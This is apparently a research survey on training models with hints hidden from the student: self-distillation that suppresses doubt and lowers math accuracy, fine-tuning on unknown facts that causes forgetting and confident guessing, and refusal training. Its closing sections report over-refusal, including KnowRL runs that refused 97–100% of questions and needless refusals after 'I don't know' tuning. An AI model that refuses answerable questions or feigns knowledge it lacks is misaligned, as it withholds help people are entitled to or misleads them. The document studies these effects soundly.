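On-policy training did pass the teacher's tone on to the student. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, a self-distillation method close to the one by Zhao and colleagues, and had GPT-5.4 count expressions of uncertainty in the students' responses. The average fell from 21.4 before training to 9.2 after self-distillation, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 24.4. These figures are lower than the word counts because GPT-5.4 counted whole expressions and was told to ignore cases such as mathematical conditions. Doubt words also changed 30 to 40 times as much as the average word, so the drop was not just part of a general shift in vocabulary.

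This happens because the training signal is especially strong where the student begins to reconsider. The gap between teacher and student was nearly seven times the average at one form of "Hmm" and about twice the average at "Wait".

One of their examples is a puzzle that asks for the number of ways to put a digit in each cell of a grid with two rows and three columns, so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The self-distilled model correctly worked out that the two digits in each column add up to 9 and that the digits in the top row add up to 8. It then allowed ten choices for each column without applying the top-row condition, and concluded that all 1,000 arrangements were valid. It checked only the sample arrangement supplied with the problem. A copy trained with reinforcement learning checked its work repeatedly and reached the correct answer, 45.

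Kim and colleagues also argue that self-distillation reduces the model's internal uncertainty. In their measurements, the average entropy of next-token probabilities fell from 0.378 to 0.248 in the DeepSeek model but barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.099, in Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode turned off. This entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and a model can assign high probability to its next token even when its answer is probably wrong. Comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy requires calibration tests.

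A second study, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller change in the rate at which models express doubt. It compared 7,200 pairs of responses to competition problems, written before and after self-distillation by thinking models, which write long private reasoning before they answer. Per thousand tokens, checking words such as "verify" fell by about 17%, hedging words such as "maybe" by 4%, and backtracking words such as "wait" by 2%. The fall per response was larger because the trained models wrote less. Much of the apparent drop in doubt therefore comes from shorter responses, although a shorter response also leaves less room to find a mistake.

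### How the teacher discourages second thoughts

Kaur and colleagues examined where the teacher and the student disagree. They call a position in the text a fork if the most likely next token has a probability below 25%. Reasoning can change direction at a fork. In a typical response from a thinking version of Qwen3-4B, about 8.3% of positions were forks when the teacher had no hint, compared with 3.5% when it could see a full solution. In a related model without long reasoning, the share stayed near 6% whatever the teacher saw.

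They then scored fixed pieces of student text with two teachers, one with the solution and one without. Each score is the teacher's log-probability for a token minus the student's, and a negative score means that training makes the student less likely to write that token. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the teacher with the solution gave "But" a score of −1.96 and "wait" a score of −4.97, which makes "wait" about 140 times less probable under the teacher than under the student. In an attempt that ended correctly, it gave one "but" a score of −12.70, a factor of more than 300,000. The teacher without the solution generally gave such words positive scores.

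The score in the failed attempt is more surprising. Ortega and colleagues' work on self-delusion suggested that an informed teacher would favour a correction when the student went wrong, but this teacher had the solution and still discouraged words that might have led to a correction. A likely reason is that the teacher predicts what a writer with the solution would put next, and such a writer seldom stops to reconsider. Kaur and colleagues show only three passages in this detail, but their counts from trained students fit the same pattern. A student used "wait" 3.79 times per thousand tokens when its larger teacher had no hint, about as often as before training, and 2.54 times when the teacher's prompt included the solution.

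### Lower accuracy

The loss was largest when the student copied fixed text. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the DeepSeek model on 800 correct responses written from the problem alone, and another on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unguided responses | Trained on solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
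| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

The solution-guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, so this comparison changes both the hint and the length. Lee and colleagues found no loss when they cut answer-blind reasoning to the length of answer-conditioned reasoning, but they removed only about a quarter of the text, and a sixfold difference in length could easily do harm by itself.

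On-policy training did less damage, and the amount varied by model. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 41%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B with long reasoning turned on. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from another model family, also finished below its starting score. Removing the private reasoning from the solution made the DeepSeek model's drop smaller but did not eliminate it. A smaller learning rate only delayed the decline.

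Kim and colleagues kept the teacher's weights fixed in their main runs. When they instead let those weights slowly follow the student's, responses became shorter and accuracy fell further, probably because the student's growing confidence made the teacher more confident too. Yang and colleagues predict this feedback from their theory. They also argue that fixing the teacher isn't a full solution, because the student stops improving once it has learned what the original model could teach.

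Kaur and colleagues ran the best control experiment. All five of their thinking models lost accuracy after self-distillation with full solutions, with average drops of 0.8 to 6.4 points across three competitions. To test whether the hint caused the drop, they also trained the smallest model with a larger teacher, both with and without the solution.

| Teacher for the Qwen3-1.7B student | Student's average score |
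|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, no hint | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |
| The student's own starting weights, with the solution | 30.8% |

The middle two rows differ only in the hint, so comparing them is the closest on-policy counterpart to the one-bit experiment by Lee and colleagues. Training with the larger teacher helped, but it did harm when the teacher saw the solution. The three competitions have only 90 problems in total, so a gap of 4.2 points is modest. But when the researchers repeated self-distillation with three random seeds, every run scored below its starting model.

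The control is also evidence against the possibility that short training attempts made the students forget how to reason for longer. Training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens, whereas the tests allowed nearly 39,000, but the student still improved under the same training limit when the teacher had no hint.

### When self-distillation helps

A low token limit can hide the loss. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models that Kaur and colleagues tested matched or beat their starting models because they finished sooner. They fell behind at 32,000 tokens or more, where the starting models benefited from the extra tokens. The teacher kept its accuracy while writing much shorter responses, since it could read the solution. The students learned to write short responses but didn't have the solution that kept the teacher accurate.

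In other subjects, the method works well. Kim and colleagues cite results in which SDPO beat reinforcement learning on chemistry and other science questions, tool use and programming, with shorter responses and fewer expressions of doubt. In chemistry, the student became more accurate as it expressed less doubt, so it may simply have had less to be unsure about.

Their explanation is task coverage, meaning how many different kinds of problem the training and test sets contain. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, which the test questions share. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests use different ones. A student that has practised one type of calculation hundreds of times can memorise the method and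 has little need to hesitate. This resembles the earlier case of a recurring hint, which the student can store in its weights.

To test the idea, they trained Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128, self-distillation soon reached high scores on the training problems, with responses as short as one-eighth the length. With 512, it began to fall behind reinforcement learning even on the training problems. On unfamiliar competition problems, the smallest training sets hurt performance most, and self-distillation on the full set still left the model scoring lower than before training. The results fit their explanation, but the experiment varied the number of mathematics problems and did not test whether a more varied chemistry set would remove the gains.

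The type of model matters too. Kaur and colleagues used a number puzzle to train two models that don't produce long reasoning, and each improved by 0.6 points. Of the two thinking models in the same experiment, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B's average score on the competitions barely changed (59.1% before training and 59.0% after) when its long reasoning was off during training and on for the test. When long reasoning was on throughout, the score fell to 53.2%.

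This may also explain some of the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported in mathematics. According to Kim and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues' student had long reasoning turned off while the teacher had it on. The teacher therefore had long reasoning as well as a hint, so the method resembles ordinary distillation from a stronger model. When Kim and colleagues tried this setup with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose at first and then declined. When both student and teacher had long reasoning on, accuracy fell from the start.

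### Does losing doubt cause the loss of accuracy?

Kim and colleagues tested this directly without the hint. During ordinary reinforcement learning, they penalised the student each time it wrote one of the ten doubt words, even in a correct attempt. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. The researchers suggest the effect was milder because the student could still express doubt in other words.

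The experiment shows that suppressing these words can do harm even without a hint. It is less clear whether the loss of doubt itself causes the harm. The words probably matter because of the work that follows them. In a mathematical argument, "wait" and "check" usually introduce a further step, so a student model that never writes "let me check" may not check its work. A model could also write "maybe" before every line and gain nothing.

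A model can also drop some expressions of doubt without losing much accuracy. Qwen3-8B with long reasoning turned on used more doubt words than the DeepSeek model. Reinforcement learning reduced their number while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Self-distillation reduced it further, and accuracy fell.

Asking the teacher to sound less certain did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues told a teacher that could see the solution to work from scratch, skip no steps and include as much uncertainty as possible. Its doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, still far below the 182.5 of a model without a solution. Students trained with this teacher did slightly better but still lost much of their accuracy. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a change of wording removed most of the loss. However, their writer had already solved every problem unaided and saw only the final answer, whereas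 a teacher that sees a complete solution has a line of reasoning to follow, whatever the instruction.

Kaur and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. They consider the lost forks a plausible explanation but say their measurements do not establish it. Their results support that caution, since the 4% drop in the hedging rate seems small next to a relative accuracy loss of up to 17%.

### The content of the hint and its format

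Besides the answer, a solution in the teacher's prompt adds a heading, a style and several thousand tokens. Any of these could change what the student learns.

The content of the hint affects what the teacher can do. In the test described earlier from *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, the correct solution helped the teacher rescue failed attempts, but an unrelated solution did not. That result is only about the teacher's own answers, though, so a student could still pick up habits from a teacher whose hint was useless.

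Richer hints also do more harm. Kaur and colleagues used the same training recipe but gave some teachers only the final answer and others the full solution. Students of the answer-only teachers stayed closer to their original accuracy and response length when they had plenty of tokens, although they gained less under short token limits. The full solution gives the teacher more information, but it also gives it a finished, direct piece of reasoning to continue in the same style, and this comparison can't show which of the two causes the difference.

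A useful test would be to train students with an unrelated solution in the teacher's prompt, which keeps the format but removes the useful content. References to "the reference solution" should persist, since the prompt's heading would still supply the phrase. In the experiment by Penaloza and colleagues, flagged terms were more frequent with bare tool names, which also suggests that such references depend on more than content. Expressions of doubt might also become less frequent if the teacher copies the style of any polished solution. Accuracy is harder to predict. If students did as well with an unrelated solution as with the right one, the gains that developers credit to the hidden answer would need another source, such as the extra practice or the changed prompt.

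### Letting the hint set only the size of an update

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called RLSD, which keeps the hint but no longer trains the student to imitate the teacher.

1. The student writes several attempts at a problem without the hint.
2. A program checks each final answer. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, attempts that do better than the group average receive a positive score A, and worse ones a negative score.
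3. The same model reads each attempt again with the correct answer in its prompt. For each token, the method divides the probability with the hint by the probability without it.
4. In a good attempt, tokens that the hint makes more likely receive a larger share of the credit. In a bad attempt, tokens that the hint makes less likely receive a larger share of the blame.

The weight for a token is

w = (probability with the hint / probability without it)^sign(A),

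and the method limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2. Because w is always positive, the hint can never turn blame into credit. Suppose the student writes "2x = 4" on the way to a correct answer, and the hint doubles the probability of the "4". The ratio of 2 becomes 1.2 after the limit, so the token is reinforced a little more than its neighbours. Under self-distillation, by contrast, the teacher could reinforce a token in an attempt that ended in the wrong answer.

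RLSD averaged 56.2% on the five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 52.5% for self-distillation. At the start of training, the method averages the hint-based weight with an ordinary weight of 1, so the hint changes each token's update by at most 10%. The hint's influence shrinks to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, and the rest of the run is ordinary reinforcement learning. A gain of 2.3 points from such a small change is surprising and needs to be replicated on other models.

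The RLSD and self-distillation runs differed in several ways. RLSD used only the final answer as its hint, while self-distillation used a full chain of reasoning, which Kaur and colleagues found more harmful. The learning rate was also ten times as high for self-distillation. Both differences may have contributed to self-distillation's decline after 20 steps.

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that RLSD does not teach a model to cite hidden solutions, but they do not count how often the trained model does so. The proof relies on the fact that training reinforces only what the student writes, so a phrase the student has zero probability of writing can never be reinforced. However, language models give almost every phrase some probability. If the student happens to write "the reference solution" in a successful attempt, the update reinforces those words along with the rest, and slightly more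 strongly if the hint makes them more likely. With a limit of 10%, this effect should be weak, and the same accident can happen in reinforcement learning without a hint. Counting the references in the trained model's answers would show whether this matters.

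## Controlled studies of facts the model did not know

A student model cannot work out where an obscure town lies the way it might work out the answer to a mathematics problem. When a training answer states such a fact, the student may learn the fact or, as Schulman conjectured, only the habit of answering. To test this, researchers first have to find out which facts the model already knows.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

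In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used short questions drawn from a public database, such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

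| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right in every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right in some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

One unknown question was "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer was Hubbard County, and the model's attempts included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. The sorting of questions into known and unknown seems sound, because even after fine-tuning the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

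Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, making up to 50 passes through each set. No test question appeared in training, so the model had to answer from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when it had fitted most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model memorised them. A simple formula describes the results well (R² = 0.86):

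accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has fitted so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of it should cost about 4 points. On such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) had found a similar result shortly before, in a smaller test. It fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on known facts, unknown facts or a mixture, and the model trained on unknown facts did worst.

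Learning unknown answers also lowered accuracy on seven types of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where a town is could make the model answer incorrectly about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to answer without regard to what it knows, as Schulman had predicted, but their breakdown by category allows another explanation.

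| Facts in the training set | Length of training | Accuracy on highly known test facts | Accuracy on unknown test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 50 passes | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| Unknown only | Best stopping point | 95.6% | 0.6% |
| Unknown only | 50 passes | 55.8% | 3.2% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model forgot the answers to almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. Bluffing would show up in the last column, on questions whose answers the model doesn't know, but accuracy can't detect it. The model was already wrong on nearly all of those questions, and "I don't know" and a wrong town both count as incorrect.

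### Forgetting old facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, study the forgetting directly. They count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the same question right before fine-tuning. They trained on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested on highly known facts kept out of training. With Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, accuracy on the test facts reached 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained on the known facts alone, accuracy did not fall this way and finished at 95.8%, so the loss came from the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

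They considered three causes. The model might learn a general habit of answering, which is Schulman's explanation. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with stored facts about similar things.

To test why learning new facts can make a model less accurate on old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both cases. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with codes lowered it by at most 4. If the damage came from a general habit of answering or from limited capacity, it should have been similar in both cases.

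They also tried names containing one or two code-like pieces. With 10,000 places, the loss was 10.3 points for pure names, 7.2 and 3.8 points for the mixtures, and 2.1 points for codes. The loss was larger when the model's internal representations of the invented places more closely resembled those of real cities before training.

Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which each subject has a vector k and each answer a vector u. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

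η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first factor is the push toward the new answer, and the second is the similarity between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan toward Greece as well. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece gives an equal push, but the code has so little in common with Milan that Milan stays in Italy.

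Their proposed remedy is also called self-distillation, but its teacher is not given a hint. They train the model on known facts for one pass, freeze a copy, and then train the model on all the facts, penalising it when its predictions move away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning (a gap of less than 1.5 points) and lost about 2 points on old facts instead of 15. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. The method also helped on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, where it reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

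A simpler way to teach only a format is to update just the attention layers, which pass information between words. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned to answer in the right form, picked up 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones.

This is strong evidence about forgetting, but it leaves Schulman's conjecture mostly untested. The conjecture is about questions the model can't answer, and Kaplan and colleagues scored questions it could answer. A model trained on a million codes may still place Milan in Italy but confidently name a country for a code it has never seen, and their scores don't count such answers.

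The two problems can also overlap, when a habit learned in training damages recall of known facts. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proves that training a simplified model on little-known facts can teach it to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has the right one stored. In the paper's experiments with two seven-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on lesser-known facts reduced accuracy by 5–10%. This habit is a less likely explanation for the results with invented places, because a model that has learned a million of them correctly must be using their names.

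### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied what a model predicts about people it has never encountered. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies with details such as birthplace, university and employer. The models first learned how common each value was overall, such as the share of people who live in Cairo. They stayed at that level for some time before learning about individuals.

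During the plateau, such a model behaved like the ideal student in the example of the French firms and gave each city a probability equal to its overall frequency. As soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in its training data. It was less confident about them than about people it knew, but still overconfident. Memorising had made it less like the ideal student, whose token probabilities would still be calibrated for people outside the training data.

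Nobody had fine-tuned these models or removed a document from a prompt. Ordinary training on correct text was enough.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on new people lost much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in helped only partly. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this forgetting, which agrees with the known-only control of Kaplan and colleagues.

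### What the model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the habit most directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They measured how unfamiliar each question was to Llama 2 7B by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. For trivia questions, this was the number of wrong answers in 12 attempts.

Their hypothesis is that the model can't easily fit the unfamiliar training examples one by one, so it finds a single guess that does as well as possible on all of them:

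P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the training answer to example i, and L is the loss. This guess does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning it is simply the mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples had, much like the average teacher that an ideal student imitates when it can't see the hint. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

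They first tested this by training two models on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the second model's set, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whichever letter was correct.

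For trivia, they compared three ways of labelling the same questions:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions only, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers spread at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

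The random control shows that a model learns when to abstain only if the phrase is attached to the questions that particular model can't answer.

This supports the behaviour-cloning argument more directly than the studies of forgetting do, because confident answers to unfamiliar training questions became the model's default. The experiment does not establish that training on true answers made the model bluff more, because Llama 2 had already guessed wrongly on the unfamiliar questions when Kang and colleagues measured familiarity. Xu compared a model before and after training and found that it stopped abstaining, but tested only twelve questions.

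### Biographies written with Wikipedia open

In a pilot study, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on text whose writer had been given a document, but left the document out of the training prompt. None of the experiments above did this, so the pilot is the closest test of whether such training teaches a model to feign knowledge it lacks.

Lin and colleagues gave the original Llama-2 7B the request "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name. The model wrote ten biographies for each of 495 people in two ways. For one set, it saw five example biographies and wrote from memory. For the other, its prompt also included ten Wikipedia passages. They then trained one copy of the model on each set, with the passages removed, and asked both copies for biographies of 183 other people, again without passages.

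They scored the results with FActScore, a program that splits a biography into individual statements and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the average percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports.

| Model, all Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct statements per biography | False statements per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
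| Fine-tuned on text written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on text written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference-trained on its own text, more accurate over less accurate | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference-trained to favour text written with passages | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The text written with passages was much more accurate than the text written from memory, but the student trained on it was less accurate, making about two more false statements per biography and no more correct ones than the student trained on text written from memory. This is consistent with the student having learned to write at the teacher's level of detail without being able to get the details right. The test biographies were about new people, so facts memorised from the training biographies were unlikely to help much.

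The comparison is nearly fair, because the people, the model and the training were the same and only the writer's access to Wikipedia differed. But the effect is small. Fine-tuning on text written from memory lowered the score by 1.2 points, and fine-tuning on text written with the passages lowered it by a further 2.2. Lin and colleagues give one score per model without a margin of error, and a 2.2-point gap on 183 biographies could be partly chance. Interference might also contribute, since the passages brought new facts into training and the score does not separate forgotten facts from invented ones.

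The last two rows of the table come from direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of responses and trains it to make one more likely relative to the other. When Lin and colleagues always marked the biography written with passages as preferred over the one written from memory, false statements rose to 34.9 per biography, over 50% more than the untrained model made. This increase is far too large to be due to chance.

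A plausible reason is that preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the two texts. Text written with Wikipedia open probably contains more exact dates, titles and places, and a model can learn to be more specific without learning more facts. Length alone doesn't explain the result. For the people in the test set, the untrained model made slightly fewer statements with the passages than without them (34.5 against 36.4), but the preference-trained model made 47.6. The trained model seems to have exaggerated the difference in style well beyond its source.

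The other preference-trained model learned to prefer the more accurate of two biographies it had written from memory. It became a little more accurate than the untrained model, so the training method is not in itself at fault.

Lin and colleagues applied the lesson to a 70-billion-parameter assistant. Human writers, like a model with documents, know things that the model being trained does not, so for requests that needed facts, the researchers replaced the human-written training answers with the model's own. FActScore on biographies rose from 44.7 to 49.5. The model trained on human answers had stated more correct facts than the original model prompted with examples (21.1 against 15.3), but also about twice as many false ones (26.8 against 13.5).

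That result has not held up well. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the 70-billion-parameter models and found scores of 53.9 with human answers and 54.6 with the model's own, a gain of 0.7 points compared with 4.8 in the original. After a further stage of preference training, the gain was 2.6 points compared with 5.6. They had to replace some components that had not been released, which may partly explain the smaller gains. They reproduced only the comparison with human-written answers, not the pilot with Wikipedia passages.

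### When the student learns what the document contained

A student can also learn the contents of documents shown to its teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues developed Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT, 2026), a form of on-policy self-distillation. According to Xu, a student reached 75% strict accuracy on new facts when its teacher saw a source article, and 89% when the teacher also saw a worked answer to the question.

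The fuller hint helped here, whereas in mathematics fuller hints often did more harm. The likely reason is that the tests measure different things. The SDFT test measures whether the student has absorbed particular new facts. An article containing those facts is a hint whose content the student can store in its weights, and a worked answer shows the teacher which of the facts the question needs. In the biography pilot, the students were asked about people whose Wikipedia pages had played no part in training, so they had no stored facts from those pages to draw on. The same student could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, so an accuracy of 89% on new facts does not show what the model will say about an article it never saw.

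*GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) tested a method that removes documents and found a gain on unseen questions. The training loop used Qwen3-4B-Base in two roles. The documents came from a collection of mathematical web pages, and a different model wrote one question for each document.

1. The tutor, with the document in its prompt, writes eight solutions to a question.
2. If fewer than four reach the same answer, the method skips the question. Otherwise it keeps the solutions that reach the most common answer.
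3. A keyword filter discards solutions that refer to the document.
4. The student, which sees only the question, trains mainly on the full text of the remaining solutions.

On 50 new questions without documents, the student's accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. Without the agreement rule, it reached 54%. Training on the final answers alone lowered accuracy to between 10% and 12%. On four public mathematics tests, the student's average rose from 20.2% to 35.4%.

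The gap between 62% and 54% is only four answers out of 50, though the agreement rule also did better on the public tests (35.4% against 31.1%). Part of the gain may come from better formatting. The starting model had no training as an assistant, and Stein and colleagues note that the student afterwards more often finished with an answer in the required format. The results still show that text written with a document in view can teach a student something useful that carries over to new questions.

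These were mathematics questions, however, which a student can often solve without the page they came from. Stein and colleagues argue that the agreement rule removes reasoning that depends on the document. That may be true where the tutor has to calculate, but it seems wrong for facts. Eight tutors that can read a lease will agree that the firm signed it in Lyon. Their agreement shows that the answer is probably correct, but not whether the student could have known it. A better check would be whether the student can sometimes reach the answer without the document.

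Stein and colleagues call the keyword filter essential for stopping the student from citing evidence it won't have. That fits Xu's finding that students cite worked solutions about as often as their training texts do. But a filter for phrases such as "the document states" doesn't remove unsupported dates or names.

### Training a model to say it doesn't know

If the training answers to unfamiliar questions set the model's default response to such questions, a developer can change that default by changing those answers. Refusal-aware tuning does this by testing which questions the model can answer, replacing the training answers to the rest with "I don't know", and fine-tuning on the result.

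Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set that was half unknown. The last two columns below follow from the two before them.

| Answers to unknown training questions | Training | Test questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Best stopping point | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
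| True answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, and long training no longer made the remaining answers less accurate. But the model also gave fewer right answers, 36.3% instead of 43.0% at the best stopping point. If both models otherwise had the same knowledge, about one refusal in six was needless. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a medical assistant but might not be for a quiz game.

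Labeling every unfamiliar question "I don't know" prevents the model from learning the answers, which is a problem when training is meant to add knowledge. The labels also depend on the model, so a set made for one model will teach another to refuse questions it can answer. Sorting known from unknown facts is much harder in long texts than in one-line questions, because a single biography may mix both.

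Reinforcement learning, the remedy Schulman proposed, can reward abstention without anyone first sorting the questions by whether the model knows the answer. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained on them when abstaining scored 0. With abstention at 0, an answer that is right with probability p scores 5p − 3 on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above 60%.

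The balance between answering and declining can be fragile in practice. Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model scores better on average by declining when its chance of being right is below two-thirds. In four of their five training runs, the model ended up refusing about 97% to 100% of the time. In the fifth, which used the published settings and began with supervised training, it ended up refusing 0.2% of the time. The rewards were the same in all five runs, so the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting point.

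They also tested the model that KnowRL's developers had released, on 500 hard factual questions. Its reported accuracy, which excludes refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while refusals rose from 10% to 93%. Right answers fell from nine to two and wrong answers from about 440 to 33, so nearly all the refusals were justified on questions this hard. Because the test included only hard questions, it can't show how many easy ones the model would now refuse.

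The opposite failure is possible too. FAITH, another method in the same comparison, estimates whether the model knows each answer and rewards the model for refusing when it doesn't. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, FAITH classed 17% to 56% of the questions in four datasets as unknown, but the trained model refused almost none of them. The supervised stage had used only short, correct answers, so there may have been no refusals for the reward to strengthen. Goldberg conceded this difficulty.

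## Observational evidence: medical reports, captions and deployed models

Hospital archives contain a lot of hint-conditioned text that nobody wrote for an experiment. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray often has the patient's earlier X-rays open too, and compares them in the report. Developers then pair each report with a single image and train a model to write the report from that image alone. The model cannot infer the earlier X-ray from the new one or memorise it, so theory predicts that it will learn to write comparisons with X-rays it has not seen.

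### Chest X-ray reports that mention earlier scans

In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 reports and their images, for 18 words that suggest a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior". At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports. The true share of reports with a comparison is lower, because "change" also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine". Models trained on these reports also write comparisons. Given a single image, one such model, R2Gen, wrote that "the cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes are stable".

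Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model to find and delete the offending words, which cut the number of keywords in the collection from 259,376 to 82,074. They then retrained an existing report system on the edited text and describe its output as having far fewer false references. But that system picks the existing report or sentences that best match the image instead of composing new ones, so if its library contains fewer comparisons, its output will too, whatever the model has learned.

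*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) is a better test, because its model, RadTex, writes its own text. A program that searches for typical phrases found references to earlier studies in 43.0% of the reports RadTex wrote after ordinary training. The researchers used the same program to delete every sentence containing such references from the training reports, then restarted training, after which the false references fell by 99.8%.

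This is strong causal evidence, since the researchers changed the training text but kept the images the same. But the exact figure probably overstates the improvement, because a program that misses a phrase in the training reports will also miss it in the model's output. A sample report from the final RadTex model, which was trained on the filtered text, describes the mediastinal contours as "stable in appearance" and an effusion as "residual", both of which imply an earlier scan.

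The deletion also lowered RadTex's score for naming the right conditions by 4.0%. One likely reason is that a sentence such as "the small left effusion is unchanged" contains both a finding and a comparison, so deleting it removes both. Rewriting it as "there is a small left effusion" would keep the finding. Ramesh and colleagues tried this kind of rewriting with GPT-3, but the results matched human edits less closely than deletion did, and they estimated that rewriting the whole collection would cost $16,560.

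### Removing the habit after training

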